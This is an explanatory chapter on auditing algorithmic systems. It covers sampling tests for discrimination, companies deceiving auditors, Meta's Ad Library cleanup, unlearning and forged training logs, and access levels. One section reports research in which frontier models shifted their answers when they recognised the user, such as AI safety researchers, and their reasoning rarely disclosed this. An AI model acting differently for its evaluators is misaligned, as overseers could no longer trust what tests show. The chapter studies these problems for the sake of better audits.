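Access to the code can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. If the auditor can see that a program treats all incomes above a certain level alike, one test covers them all. Developers can also prove mathematically that a program always behaves in a certain way, as Airbus has done for some aircraft software. Such a proof shows only that the software matches its specification, which may be flawed.

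### Patterns without explanations

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2017) accepted that auditing has limits but argued that it should remain an important way to find biased algorithms. Without examining how a system decides, an auditor can compare its inputs with its outputs and notice that it regularly disadvantages some group.

Social scientists have long studied human decisions by testing from the outside. In a study of car dealers by Ian Ayres, which Kroll and colleagues also cite, testers all used the same negotiating strategy, but dealers gave women and Black testers worse prices than white men. Ayres could show this without knowing what the dealers were thinking or testing every showroom in the country.

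Kim's stronger argument is that technical guarantees can miss bias altogether, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. The vendor of the fraud model might prove that its software never reads the field for disability. But if earlier caseworkers stopped disabled people's payments too readily, and the vendor trained the model on those cases, the model may have learned to flag traits that disabled claimants tend to share. Detecting this requires checking whom the model flags.

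The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want different things from an audit. Kroll and colleagues want to know what a program will do with any input, including one that nobody has tried. An auditor looking for discrimination usually wants an average over many people, which a random sample can estimate well. Suppose an auditor runs 5,000 old claims from each of two districts through a model, and it flags 9 per cent from one and 4 per cent from the other. The gap is about ten standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even though countless possible claims remain untested.

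Kim's reply doesn't help much with rare failures, or with a back door that only one person knows how to open. It also leaves the cause of the gap unknown, which matters when someone has to fix the model. Auditors with inside access can look for causes, and a known pattern gives them a good reason to ask for that access.

Kroll and colleagues also suggested that American law might stop an organisation from correcting a bias found by an audit. They pointed to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. Kim thinks this misreads the case, since revising an algorithm for future applicants does not take anything away from identifiable people because of race, as the city did.

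Kim has since argued for more than lawsuits and voluntary audits. According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), she argues in a recent article that fair algorithmic decisions will require combining traditional discrimination law with broader systems for overseeing algorithms.

### When the answers may not be honest

All these methods assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else, which is not always true. Volkswagen, another of Kroll and colleagues' examples, designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. The temptation may be greater with online services, because regulators normally have to announce an audit in advance, according to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. A company could then give the auditor different answers from the ones its users get.

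The answers auditors get can also differ by accident from those users get. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and other researchers found errors in data the company had given them. Whether the difference is deliberate or accidental, the test results no longer describe what users experience.

A few altered answers can be enough to change an audit's result. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many a company would need to alter to pass a test of demographic parity. Each altered answer changes the rate of one group only, and it changes it most in the smaller group, by one divided by that group's size. This gives a lower bound, rounded up to a whole number:

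altered answers ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

In their example, an auditor asks 400 questions, 200 about each group, and the true gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The company can hide this excess by altering only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. The standard error in an audit of this size can be 0.05, so two altered answers would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Hiding a gap is easier when the groups are unequal in size. If only 40 of the 400 questions concern the smaller group, altering four answers could hide an excess of 0.10.

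The auditor can catch this by including some questions whose true answers they already know, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. The auditor might collect canaries by using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. In the benefit case, the agency's logs already contain scores the model gave real claimants before anyone announced an audit, though the auditor would have to check that the vendor had not changed the model version since.

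If the company alters *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has included *k* canaries, the chance of catching at least one alteration is:

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

Suppose *q*, the probability that the company cannot recognise a given canary, is 0.8, and the company alters 2 answers in 400. Five canaries give the auditor a 2 per cent chance of noticing, and fifty give 18 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take about 750 canaries, which is more than the number of questions in the audit. This is the problem of rare failures again, since only 1 answer in 200 is altered. Bigger deceptions are easier to catch. If the company has to alter 40 answers, twenty canaries give the auditor an 81 per cent chance of noticing.

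An auditor can also use cases that people have labelled independently, such as posts that a content filter clearly ought to allow. A mismatch here is weaker evidence of tampering, because a model makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with its answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore have the auditor decide in advance how much disagreement to accept, and treat anything beyond that as a sign of tampering. They also prove that the auditor has to keep these reference cases secret, which makes a well-known public dataset a poor choice. A company that knows the cases can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, at least when some set of fair answers would be believable.

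### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose that the auditor also hide which questions it uses in the audit. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of questions, perhaps 2,000. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks 400 questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.

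The last step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position of the answer it wants and zeros everywhere else. The company combines this list, which it can't decrypt, with its table of answers and returns a result that only the auditor can read. Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a table large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers. The company doesn't reveal more of its model than in an ordinary audit, because the auditor still sees only 400 answers.

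A company that wants to cheat now has to alter answers throughout the large set. Hiding an excess of 0.01 would take at least 10 alterations in a balanced set of 2,000, compared with 2 when the company knew the 400 questions. Both are 0.5% of the answers, and the chance of detection depends on that proportion, so the larger number alone doesn't make detection more likely. The change helps because the company doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will draw, so it has to reduce the gap by more than the rules require to be fairly sure of passing.

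In simulations on three datasets, in which the company tried to hide half of its gap, this roughly doubled the auditor's chance of catching it. With fifty canaries, the chance rose from 68 to 90 per cent for race in the COMPAS data. In a hate speech dataset, where the smaller group was only 8 per cent of the total, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent, which is still too low to be of much use.

The doubling depends on how the simulated company behaves. In all seven tests, the reported number of alterations matches a company that removes its entire gap. Removing half the gap would have met the limit, so the company alters twice the proportion of answers that meeting the limit requires. The mathematics shows how many alterations are enough to pass reliably, but not that a company needs that many. A company willing to accept a roughly even chance of failing could reduce the gap just to the limit,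 and would be no easier to catch than before.

Godinot and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept and point out other limits. Both sides know the large set, so a company could behave well on those 2,000 questions and badly on everything else. The method also needs a regulator that can make companies take part. It does prevent the easiest form of cheating, correcting only the answers that the auditor will see.

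### Meta's Ad Library

Something close to that easiest form has already happened, according to internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters (2025). In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, many with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent.

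Meta realised that regulators were searching its public database of advertisements, the Ad Library, as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for most, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

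By the end, the searches found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese politician said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule that Meta feared. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

Meta denies misleading anyone. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Meta did delete the advertisements, which presumably spared some people in Japan from a scam.

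Even so, the searches were no longer a fair sample. Meta had cleaned up the part of its platform that the regulators looked at, so they learned little about the rest. It had not falsified any results, unlike the company in Godinot and colleagues' model. The 3/*n* bound does not apply when the audited company has already run the same searches and deleted what it found, so four days without a scam advertisement were less encouraging than they would normally be.

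A regulator in this position could change its search terms often, keep them secret, and compare the results with evidence that the company does not control. Some governments already collect such evidence. In early 2024, Singapore's police reported that more than 90 per cent of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. Taiwan has built its own AI system to scan Meta's advertisements and a website where citizens can report them. If searches of the Ad Library find few scams while reports from victims stay high, the regulator has good reason to distrust the searches.

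### Models that respond to who is asking

A chatbot test can go wrong even if nobody at the company interferes, because the model may respond to clues about who is testing it. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined whether models behave differently when they appear to know the user.

The main tests used versions of Anthropic's model Claude inside Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the email address on the user's account. The researchers made up sessions for 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the American public. Every identity asked the same questions. Claude had to grade another answer out of ten, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, say how confident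 it was that it would act as it had just said, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

The differences were small on average. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own future actions with well-known people in AI than with the general public, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower. The differences were larger for a few people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat the borderline requests with suspicion. Zhong and colleagues stress that these differences are not evidence about the people named, and think they are almost certainly an accident of training.

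The effect extended beyond Claude. The researchers tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16.

Reading a model's written reasoning rarely revealed this. In the main tests, the available summaries of Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user in 64 per cent of its reasoning when given Askell's name. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent.

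This falls short of showing that models deceive their auditors. The researchers concentrated on tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot, and several tasks that were more objective had shown none. They also mostly measured how models answer set questions, not how well they do important work. But many safety tests use invented people and companies, and Zhong and colleagues think such tests may miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An auditor who writes from a recognisable address may instead see behaviour that the public does not.

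Auditors can check for this as the study did, by asking the same questions under several identities, including ordinary ones and, where lawful, real organisations, and comparing the answers. They need to repeat the comparison for each model. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, people in AI safety again produced most of the largest shifts, but Askell, who had ranked first with Claude, came 45th.

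## What an audit can reveal about how a system was built

Suppose the charity tests the fraud model under several names, keeps its questions secret and gets genuine answers every time. It would learn a good deal about whom the model flags but very little about how the vendor built it, because different ways of building a model can produce the same flags. The model may flag too many disabled claimants because it learned from the decisions of prejudiced caseworkers, because the vendor bought a bad batch of data, or because a manager picked the cheapest of three designs.

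Even an auditor who has the finished model may not be able to tell how it was trained. Suppose a simple model predicts that everybody's weekly income is the average of the incomes in its training data. The vendor trains it on three people who earn 200, 300 and 400 a week, so it always predicts 300. An auditor who opens the model finds only the number 300, which could have come from those three people, from two people who earn 250 and 350, or from half the city. The auditor can rule out some training histories, such as one in which everybody earned less than 300. A real model contains millions of numbers, which let an auditor rule out many more histories, but several may still fit.

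### Machine unlearning

Now the person who earns 300 asks the vendor to delete her data, as European privacy law may entitle her to do. Deleting her record from the vendor's files does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning attempts to remove that effect.

In exact unlearning, the developer discards the model and trains a new one without the record. This takes a lot of computation, though developers can reduce it by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing model to be close to the one retraining would have produced. In one method, the developer records how much each piece of data changed the model during training, and later subtracts that change.

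But the average of 200 and 400 is also 300. If the vendor ignores the request, its model already matches the retrained one perfectly, so the match is no evidence that the vendor did anything.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that something similar can happen with neural networks, which learn in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records, works out how each record would change the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and applies the average of those changes. Two batches with no records in common can produce nearly the same average change.

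Larger batches are more likely to produce similar average changes. Suppose the changes from single records have variance σ², and each batch contains *b* records drawn at random from the same source. The chance that a batch's average lies further than ε from the mean is at most σ²/(*b*ε²). With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent for a batch of 100,000. Two batches that both lie within ε of the mean lie within 2ε of each other, so if the batches are large enough, either could replace the other.

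Each step that used the deleted record may therefore have a substitute batch that omits the record and leads to almost the same parameters. The owner could then give a second account of how the same model was trained, in which the record never appears. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. They found substitute batches that brought the parameters to within a distance of 10⁻⁴ of the originals, and about 10⁻⁶ when the batches were large.

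The paper concludes that no property of the finished parameters can establish unlearning. An owner can only make a checkable claim about the procedure it used, and that procedure must be open to outside scrutiny. The paper's strongest theorem assumes an owner who can choose the batch size and collect new data without limit, which no company can do. The weaker claim, that matching a retrained model proves little, doesn't depend on this assumption.

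### Checking a training log

If the finished model doesn't provide enough evidence, an auditor could ask for a log of the training. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals, along with the batches and settings used in between. A verifier picks one set of saved parameters, repeats the training from there with the recorded batches and settings, and checks that the result is within a small tolerance of the next saved parameters.

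Researchers invented these logs to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has only the finished model and would have to make up every step that led to it. A company that pretends to have unlearned a record has a much easier task, because it already has a genuine log and needs to change only the entries that include the record. Thudi and colleagues compare this to retouching a few photographs in an album instead of faking the whole album. The verifier can therefore confirm that each step is plausible, but not that the company took it.

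The logs are also bulky. If a model has a billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, one saved copy is 2 gigabytes and a thousand copies are 2 terabytes. Repeating every step would take about as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would check a sample of steps. The verifier also needs to see the training data, which for the fraud model means thousands of people's benefit files.

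Researchers disagree about whether a company could get away with altering such a log. Checks of the log tolerate small errors because computers don't repeat long calculations perfectly. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounding errors, and graphics processors add them in whatever order is fastest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this noise by repeating the recorded training of four small models ten times, then measured the errors left by the known methods of substituting data.

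When the company had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary noise in two common number formats and about 100 times in a coarser one, so a verifier who knew the normal level of noise would notice. Replacing one record in a large batch was easier. Those errors ranged from ten times to nearly 100,000 times the noise, though in the coarser format some were no larger than the noise.

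Substitution worked best for records the model already handled well, because those records hardly change the model. But a single convincing substitution would not be enough. Training programs go through the data many times, so the company would have to replace the record at every appearance, including early ones when the model still had a lot to learn from it.

It is difficult for the verifier to choose a tolerance. When Suliman and colleagues repeated the digit model's training, the noise was about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. With the software set to give repeatable results, it was zero on the same card but 10⁻⁶ across cards. A verifier who set the tolerance by its own machine could easily reject an honest company that had used a different one. Baluta and others, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error at all, and have proved that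 the existing methods of substitution cannot meet that standard. A zero-error standard works if the verifier has the original hardware and software, but often it won't have them.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimated what share of possible records could substitute for a deleted one. If a record consists of *d* numbers, the share whose effect on training falls within ε of the original's shrinks roughly like ε to the power (*d* − *r*)/2, where *r* is smaller than *d* and depends on the model. With *d* − *r* = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁻²⁰. A company would therefore have to construct such a record, since it would not find one by chance, and Dixit and colleagues expect constructed records to look odd enough for statistical tests to detect.

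That last step seems too quick, because a slightly altered copy of the deleted record would often look ordinary and have almost the same effect on training. Even a tiny set of possible substitutes can include records that look natural. An auditor would do better to ask where each record came from. In the benefit case, it could check the vendor's training files against the case numbers of the agencies that supplied them.

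The replies weaken the practical threat more than the theoretical one. The known methods leave traces that a well-informed verifier could find, at least in small models. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had under 6 million parameters. They suspect that finding an exact substitute made of valid data is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

### Proofs of training

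A company can use cryptography to prove how it trained a model without showing the auditor the data. As with the proofs of procedural regularity described under traceability, the company commits to its training data and its model, then proves in zero knowledge that a stated training procedure produces the model from the data. The proof fails if the company used a different procedure or changed the data afterwards.

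Even with a valid proof, the company could choose permitted batches that imitate the effect of a deleted record. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving unlearning in zero knowledge, therefore includes defences against two published ways of doing this.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier schemes that use cryptography to certify a model's properties. Most of them either depended on the company's data or model being trustworthy, or left unspecified when the company would learn what data the auditor planned to use. A company that knows the audit data before it commits to a model can prepare for it, and the proof will then be valid but misleading. Even the schemes without this weakness certify the model only on the data chosen for the audit, so an auditor who wants to know about next year's claimants still faces the sampling problems of an ordinary test.

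Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, and training a large model means repeating a large calculation many thousands of times. The company also has to prepare, because methods tied to the training process need compatible algorithms, saved records or special infrastructure (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026, *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*). The benefit agency could require this preparation in its next contract.

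More basically, a proof of one training run doesn't cover the vendor's other work. The vendor might have trained twenty models and supplied a proof for the one that did best on the audit. It might also have started from a model that someone else had trained. Suliman and colleagues note that a training log is evidence about the data only if the starting parameters were random, since otherwise the model may have learned from other data before the log began.

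Suppose a vendor has no right to use a set of medical records but trains a first model on them anyway. It uses that model to label ordinary benefit claims as suspicious or not, then trains the final model on the labelled claims. The vendor can give a flawless proof of the final training run, which used no medical records. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for everything done during that period on computers the vendor owned or rented.

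The contracts and consent forms behind the data also remain a matter for ordinary audit evidence.

### Testing for what remains of a record

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by checking whether a deleted record still affects the model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) proposes a way to check this for an unlearning method.

The auditor sets aside a pool of data, divides it into batches, and adds a random half of them to the rest of the training data. The auditor trains a model on this combined data, leaving out the other half of the pool, then runs the unlearning method to remove the added batches. Looking only at the final model, the auditor guesses which batches were unlearned and which were never used in training, and may abstain on the hard ones. If the guesses beat chance over many runs, they show that the method leaves traces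 of the removed data.

The result is a lower bound on ε, a number that describes how far unlearning falls short of retraining. Under a guarantee with a given ε, the probability of any outcome after unlearning is within a factor of e^ε of its probability after training without the data. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, while an ε of 50 allows about 5 × 10²¹, which is no guarantee.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on images and on text by Shakespeare. The methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds, consistent with that guarantee. Methods without a guarantee, such as training the model further on the remaining data, often had bounds above 50. Developers who rely on those methods probably shouldn't tell people that their data has been removed.

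This audit examines the procedure, as Thudi and colleagues recommended. It can refute a claim about a method but can't confirm one, because another auditor might find traces that this one missed. It also requires someone to run the training many times, knowing the starting parameters and the order of the data. It doesn't show whether the vendor ever applied the method to this claimant's file.

An auditor can compare a particular model before and after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues tested checks that look only at a model's outputs. About 97 per cent of their deceptive models passed these checks by giving the expected answers, although their internal representations of the supposedly forgotten data had not changed.

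Zhou and colleagues then compared the activations of the two versions on the deleted records and on similar records that the company had kept. A real deletion should change how the model processes the deleted records more than how it processes the kept ones. This comparison caught more than 99 per cent of the deceptions. It required access to some of the model's internals but not its weights, so a developer could allow it without handing over the whole model. The method assumes that the company supplies both the original model and the one it actually uses. It was also tested only on deceptions that disguised the model's outputs. A company that expected this test might try to disguise the internals too, though Zhou and colleagues argue that this would be much harder.

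Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue for focusing on what a model outputs rather than what it was trained on. They accept that a company can fabricate evidence of unlearning. They think people should prefer a model that trained on their data but comes with a guarantee against revealing private facts about them to one that never trained on it but may still reveal those facts. They want developers to state a limit on how often a model produces the unwanted output. They note that retraining without the data can't guarantee such a limit, because generative models have reproduced copyrighted material that they had never explicitly trained on.

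Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose a related criterion that an auditor can check using the released model and the original data. It avoids comparing the model with a retrained one that nobody has built, which is hard to audit. Roughly, the model's outputs should not help anyone distinguish the remaining data from the same data with the deleted records mixed in.

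Which approach is better depends on the audit's criterion. A claimant who fears that a chatbot will disclose her illness cares about its outputs, so a limit on disclosure is more useful to her than a certificate of retraining. But the council may want to know whether the vendor was allowed to use her file at all, and even faultless outputs would not establish that.

### What each kind of access adds

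Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. White-box access mainly helps with questions about the model as it is now. With it, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and use this to search for failures. An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back. In several experiments, training on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training.

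Their example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics shows why internals can provide stronger evidence than outputs. With black-box access, an auditor could collect many conversations without pandering, and the next one might still contain some. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's activations distinguish users who say they are conservative from those who say they are liberal. If they don't, the model has nothing to base this kind of pandering on. An auditor could look for nationality in the fraud model's activations in the same way. If the activations do contain nationality, the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses it.

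Auditors depend more on outside-the-box access to answer questions about development. Researchers who could examine widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that the datasets' compilers had overlooked. A developer's notes may show that the people who rated a model's answers were an unrepresentative group. Internal test results show which problems the developer already knew about and let auditors concentrate on what it didn't test.

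According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known outside audits of the leading AI systems as of January 2024 had used black-box access with at most a few documents, such as model cards. They blame developers' incentives, since wider access could expose a weak product or create legal liability. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" for verifying a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

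Developers also worry about leaks, with more justification. If a model's weights were stolen, the company could lose its main asset and people could misuse the model more easily. But auditors in other industries regularly handle secrets, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator embedded in the company during development could also watch some of the decisions being made.

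The report should state what access the auditor had. "We found no evidence that the vendor used medical records" is very weak evidence if the auditor only sent the model 500 invented claims, and much stronger if the auditor searched the training data.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of American hospital patients by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, shows how much these extra kinds of evidence can matter. The study examined a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

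The researchers worked with a large teaching hospital that used the algorithm, and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected those whose risk score was in the top 3 per cent. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

An auditor who saw only the scores and each patient's race would probably have found nothing to worry about. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. They made up 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of the patients selected automatically. The algorithm would, if anything, have appeared to favour them on a test of demographic parity.

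But when the researchers compared the scores with medical records, they found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. The researchers calculated that without this bias, 46.5 per cent of the patients selected would have been Black.

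To find the cause, the auditors needed to know the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a developer who checked its accuracy against costs would have seen no problem. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost 12 per cent more than white patients on average, although they had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses.

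Without the label, the researchers could have measured the gap in health but, as they say, could only have guessed at its cause. A wrong guess could have led to a useless remedy. For example, if the developer had blamed a shortage of Black patients in its training data and added data from more of them, the algorithm would have learned their lower costs more precisely.

The right diagnosis suggested a remedy that the developer could test. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the developer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. The new label reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

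The researchers got most of their evidence through a customer. That is encouraging for the benefit agency, which holds the scores, case files and eventual outcomes, and would mainly need the vendor to disclose the label. Once the agency knew that the vendor had used stopped payments as a stand-in for fraud, it could compare the scores with cases of proven fraud.

Even with all this data, the study could not establish why the developer chose costs. The researchers thought the choice was partly reasonable, since sicker patients usually cost more and other companies had done the same. The patients' records would look the same whether nobody at the company thought of the problem or somebody raised it and lost the argument.

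### Which evidence fits which claim

Claims about development differ in where the evidence for them survives. An auditor can recover some of it from the model, some only from records that people made at the time, and some only by asking the people who were there. In the benefit case, an auditor might sort the claims like this:

| Claim about the fraud model | Where to look | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
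| It can work out nationality from a postcode | The model | The test shows an ability, not an intention |
| It learned from this claimant's old file | The model, then the training data | The file may have left no visible trace |
| The vendor used stopped payments as the label for fraud | Training records | The vendor wrote the records |
| The vendor tried five other designs and dropped them | Records of each training run | Nobody kept the failures |
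| An engineer objected to the label and a manager overruled her | Emails and minutes, then interviews | The objection was made aloud, or people disagree about it |
| The developers believed that a stopped payment meant proven fraud | Interviews, with any notes from the time | People remember what suits them |

Evidence from the model is usually better at showing that something happened than that it didn't. If a language model completes a claimant's private letter word for word, it has very probably learned from that letter or a copy of it. If it can't complete the letter, the vendor may have left the letter out of the training data, or the model may have learned from it without memorising the words. An auditor should therefore be much more cautious about reporting that a vendor did not use some data than about reporting that it did.

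The auditor depends on records to learn about the label and the abandoned designs. Abandoned designs matter because a vendor that tried six models and kept the one with the best fairness result may have been lucky on that test, and an auditor could not detect the other five by examining the surviving model. The auditor can ask for computing bills and compare them with the training runs the vendor has declared. This check is crude, but it is hard for a vendor to prepare for after the fact.

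A complete set of training files could prove that the label was wrong without showing that any staff had noticed. Evidence of what staff knew is more likely to be in legal advice, emails and briefs, as it was in the Robodebt inquiry. Written warnings are the best evidence because nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened later.

When a warning was only spoken, the auditor has to interview people. It helps to read the records first and to question the engineer and her manager separately, since two people who agree on a detail that neither had reason to invent are more convincing than one. An internal auditor can interview them during development, while they still remember the argument. An outside auditor who arrives two years later may find that the engineer has left the company and has no duty to talk to anyone. An auditor hired by the city under an ordinary contract cannot compel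 her to answer, as a royal commission could.

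## The argument that audits come too late

By the time an outside auditor goes looking for an engineer who left two years ago, the vendor has sold its model, the agency has used it, and the claimant has gone without her money. Critics of auditing think such delays are typical and would rather put the effort into earlier checks. Their argument has four premises:

1. People make the choices that create a system's risks before any auditor looks at it.
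2. Harm happens, or becomes impossible to undo, before the auditor reports.
3. Audit findings do not reliably lead anyone to fix the problem.
4. An earlier check is available and works better.

An audit could come after both the risky choices and the harm, and change very little, but still be the best check available. The case for replacing audits therefore depends on the fourth premise.

Critics also mean different things by "too late". Audits may come after design, after release, or after a company has started using a system internally. They may also be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

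### After design

Outside audits tend to happen after deployment, when a system has already harmed people, as Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, complained. The team, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development and can end with a decision to abandon the project. It has five stages, each with its own documents:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | A question for the fraud model |
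|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could hurt | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Should a score ever lead straight to a stopped payment? |
| Mapping | Interview the people involved and start listing ways the system could fail | Stakeholder map, field study, failure analysis | Who chose the label for fraud, and why? |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records, and get the team to write missing ones | Checklist, model cards, datasheets about the training data | Where did the past cases come from? |
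| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Does a corrected flat number count as a move? |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report | Change the label, or drop the project? |

Much of this comes from older industries. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team goes through a design and asks how it could fail and what would follow. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where American manufacturers have to document each stage of development.

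Raji and colleagues apply the method to two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors find that it may exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces or make the feature optional. The other client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead. The company may cancel that project as a result of the audit.

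The hospital algorithm that predicted costs suggests that asking questions early can take little effort. Someone at the scoping stage could have asked whether spending on a patient is a good measure of how ill the patient is. But although the choice of label created the risk of bias, the developer was still able to change the label years later, and most of the bias went away.

Late changes cost more, especially for large models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) therefore recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, partly to reduce the burden on developers.

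Raji and colleagues don't report a trial of their method on a real product, so their paper gives no evidence that it catches more problems than a later audit would. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. The company can also get rid of them. Twitter eliminated its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

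Raji evidently did not think an early internal audit made a late external one unnecessary, since she went on to argue for stronger outside audits. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), she said that companies rarely publish their internal audits and "have not been reliable sources of information" about their own systems. She proposed a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit. She also proposed a board to certify auditors and a right for certified auditors to get data through a regulator.

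### After release

Verma and colleagues point out that when auditors examine a system only after release, remedies come later and harm can spread in the meantime. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm.

Suppose the fraud model wrongly stops 20 payments a week and the agency plans to use it for five years. An audit that ends the problem after one year comes too late for 1,040 claimants but protects the other 4,160. An audit before release could have protected all 5,200 if it had found the fault. When harm builds up steadily, a late audit is still worth doing, though each month of delay adds to the number of people harmed.

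This reasoning fails if one event causes most of the harm, because an audit after that event does come too late. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall the copies. In the benefit case, the agency can repay the claimant but can't give her back a flat she lost because she missed the rent.

The evidence on whether findings lead to corrections is mixed. Facebook adopted only some of its civil rights auditors' proposals, but after another audit, three companies improved their software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. That audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), found that the software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned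 women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

Other things may have changed at the three companies, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if public criticism had prompted the repairs. It also suggests that criticism has less effect on companies it doesn't name, because those companies had made less progress.

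### After internal use

Several AI systems caused trouble in 2026 while their developers were testing them or using them internally. An audit just before release comes too late to prevent such incidents.

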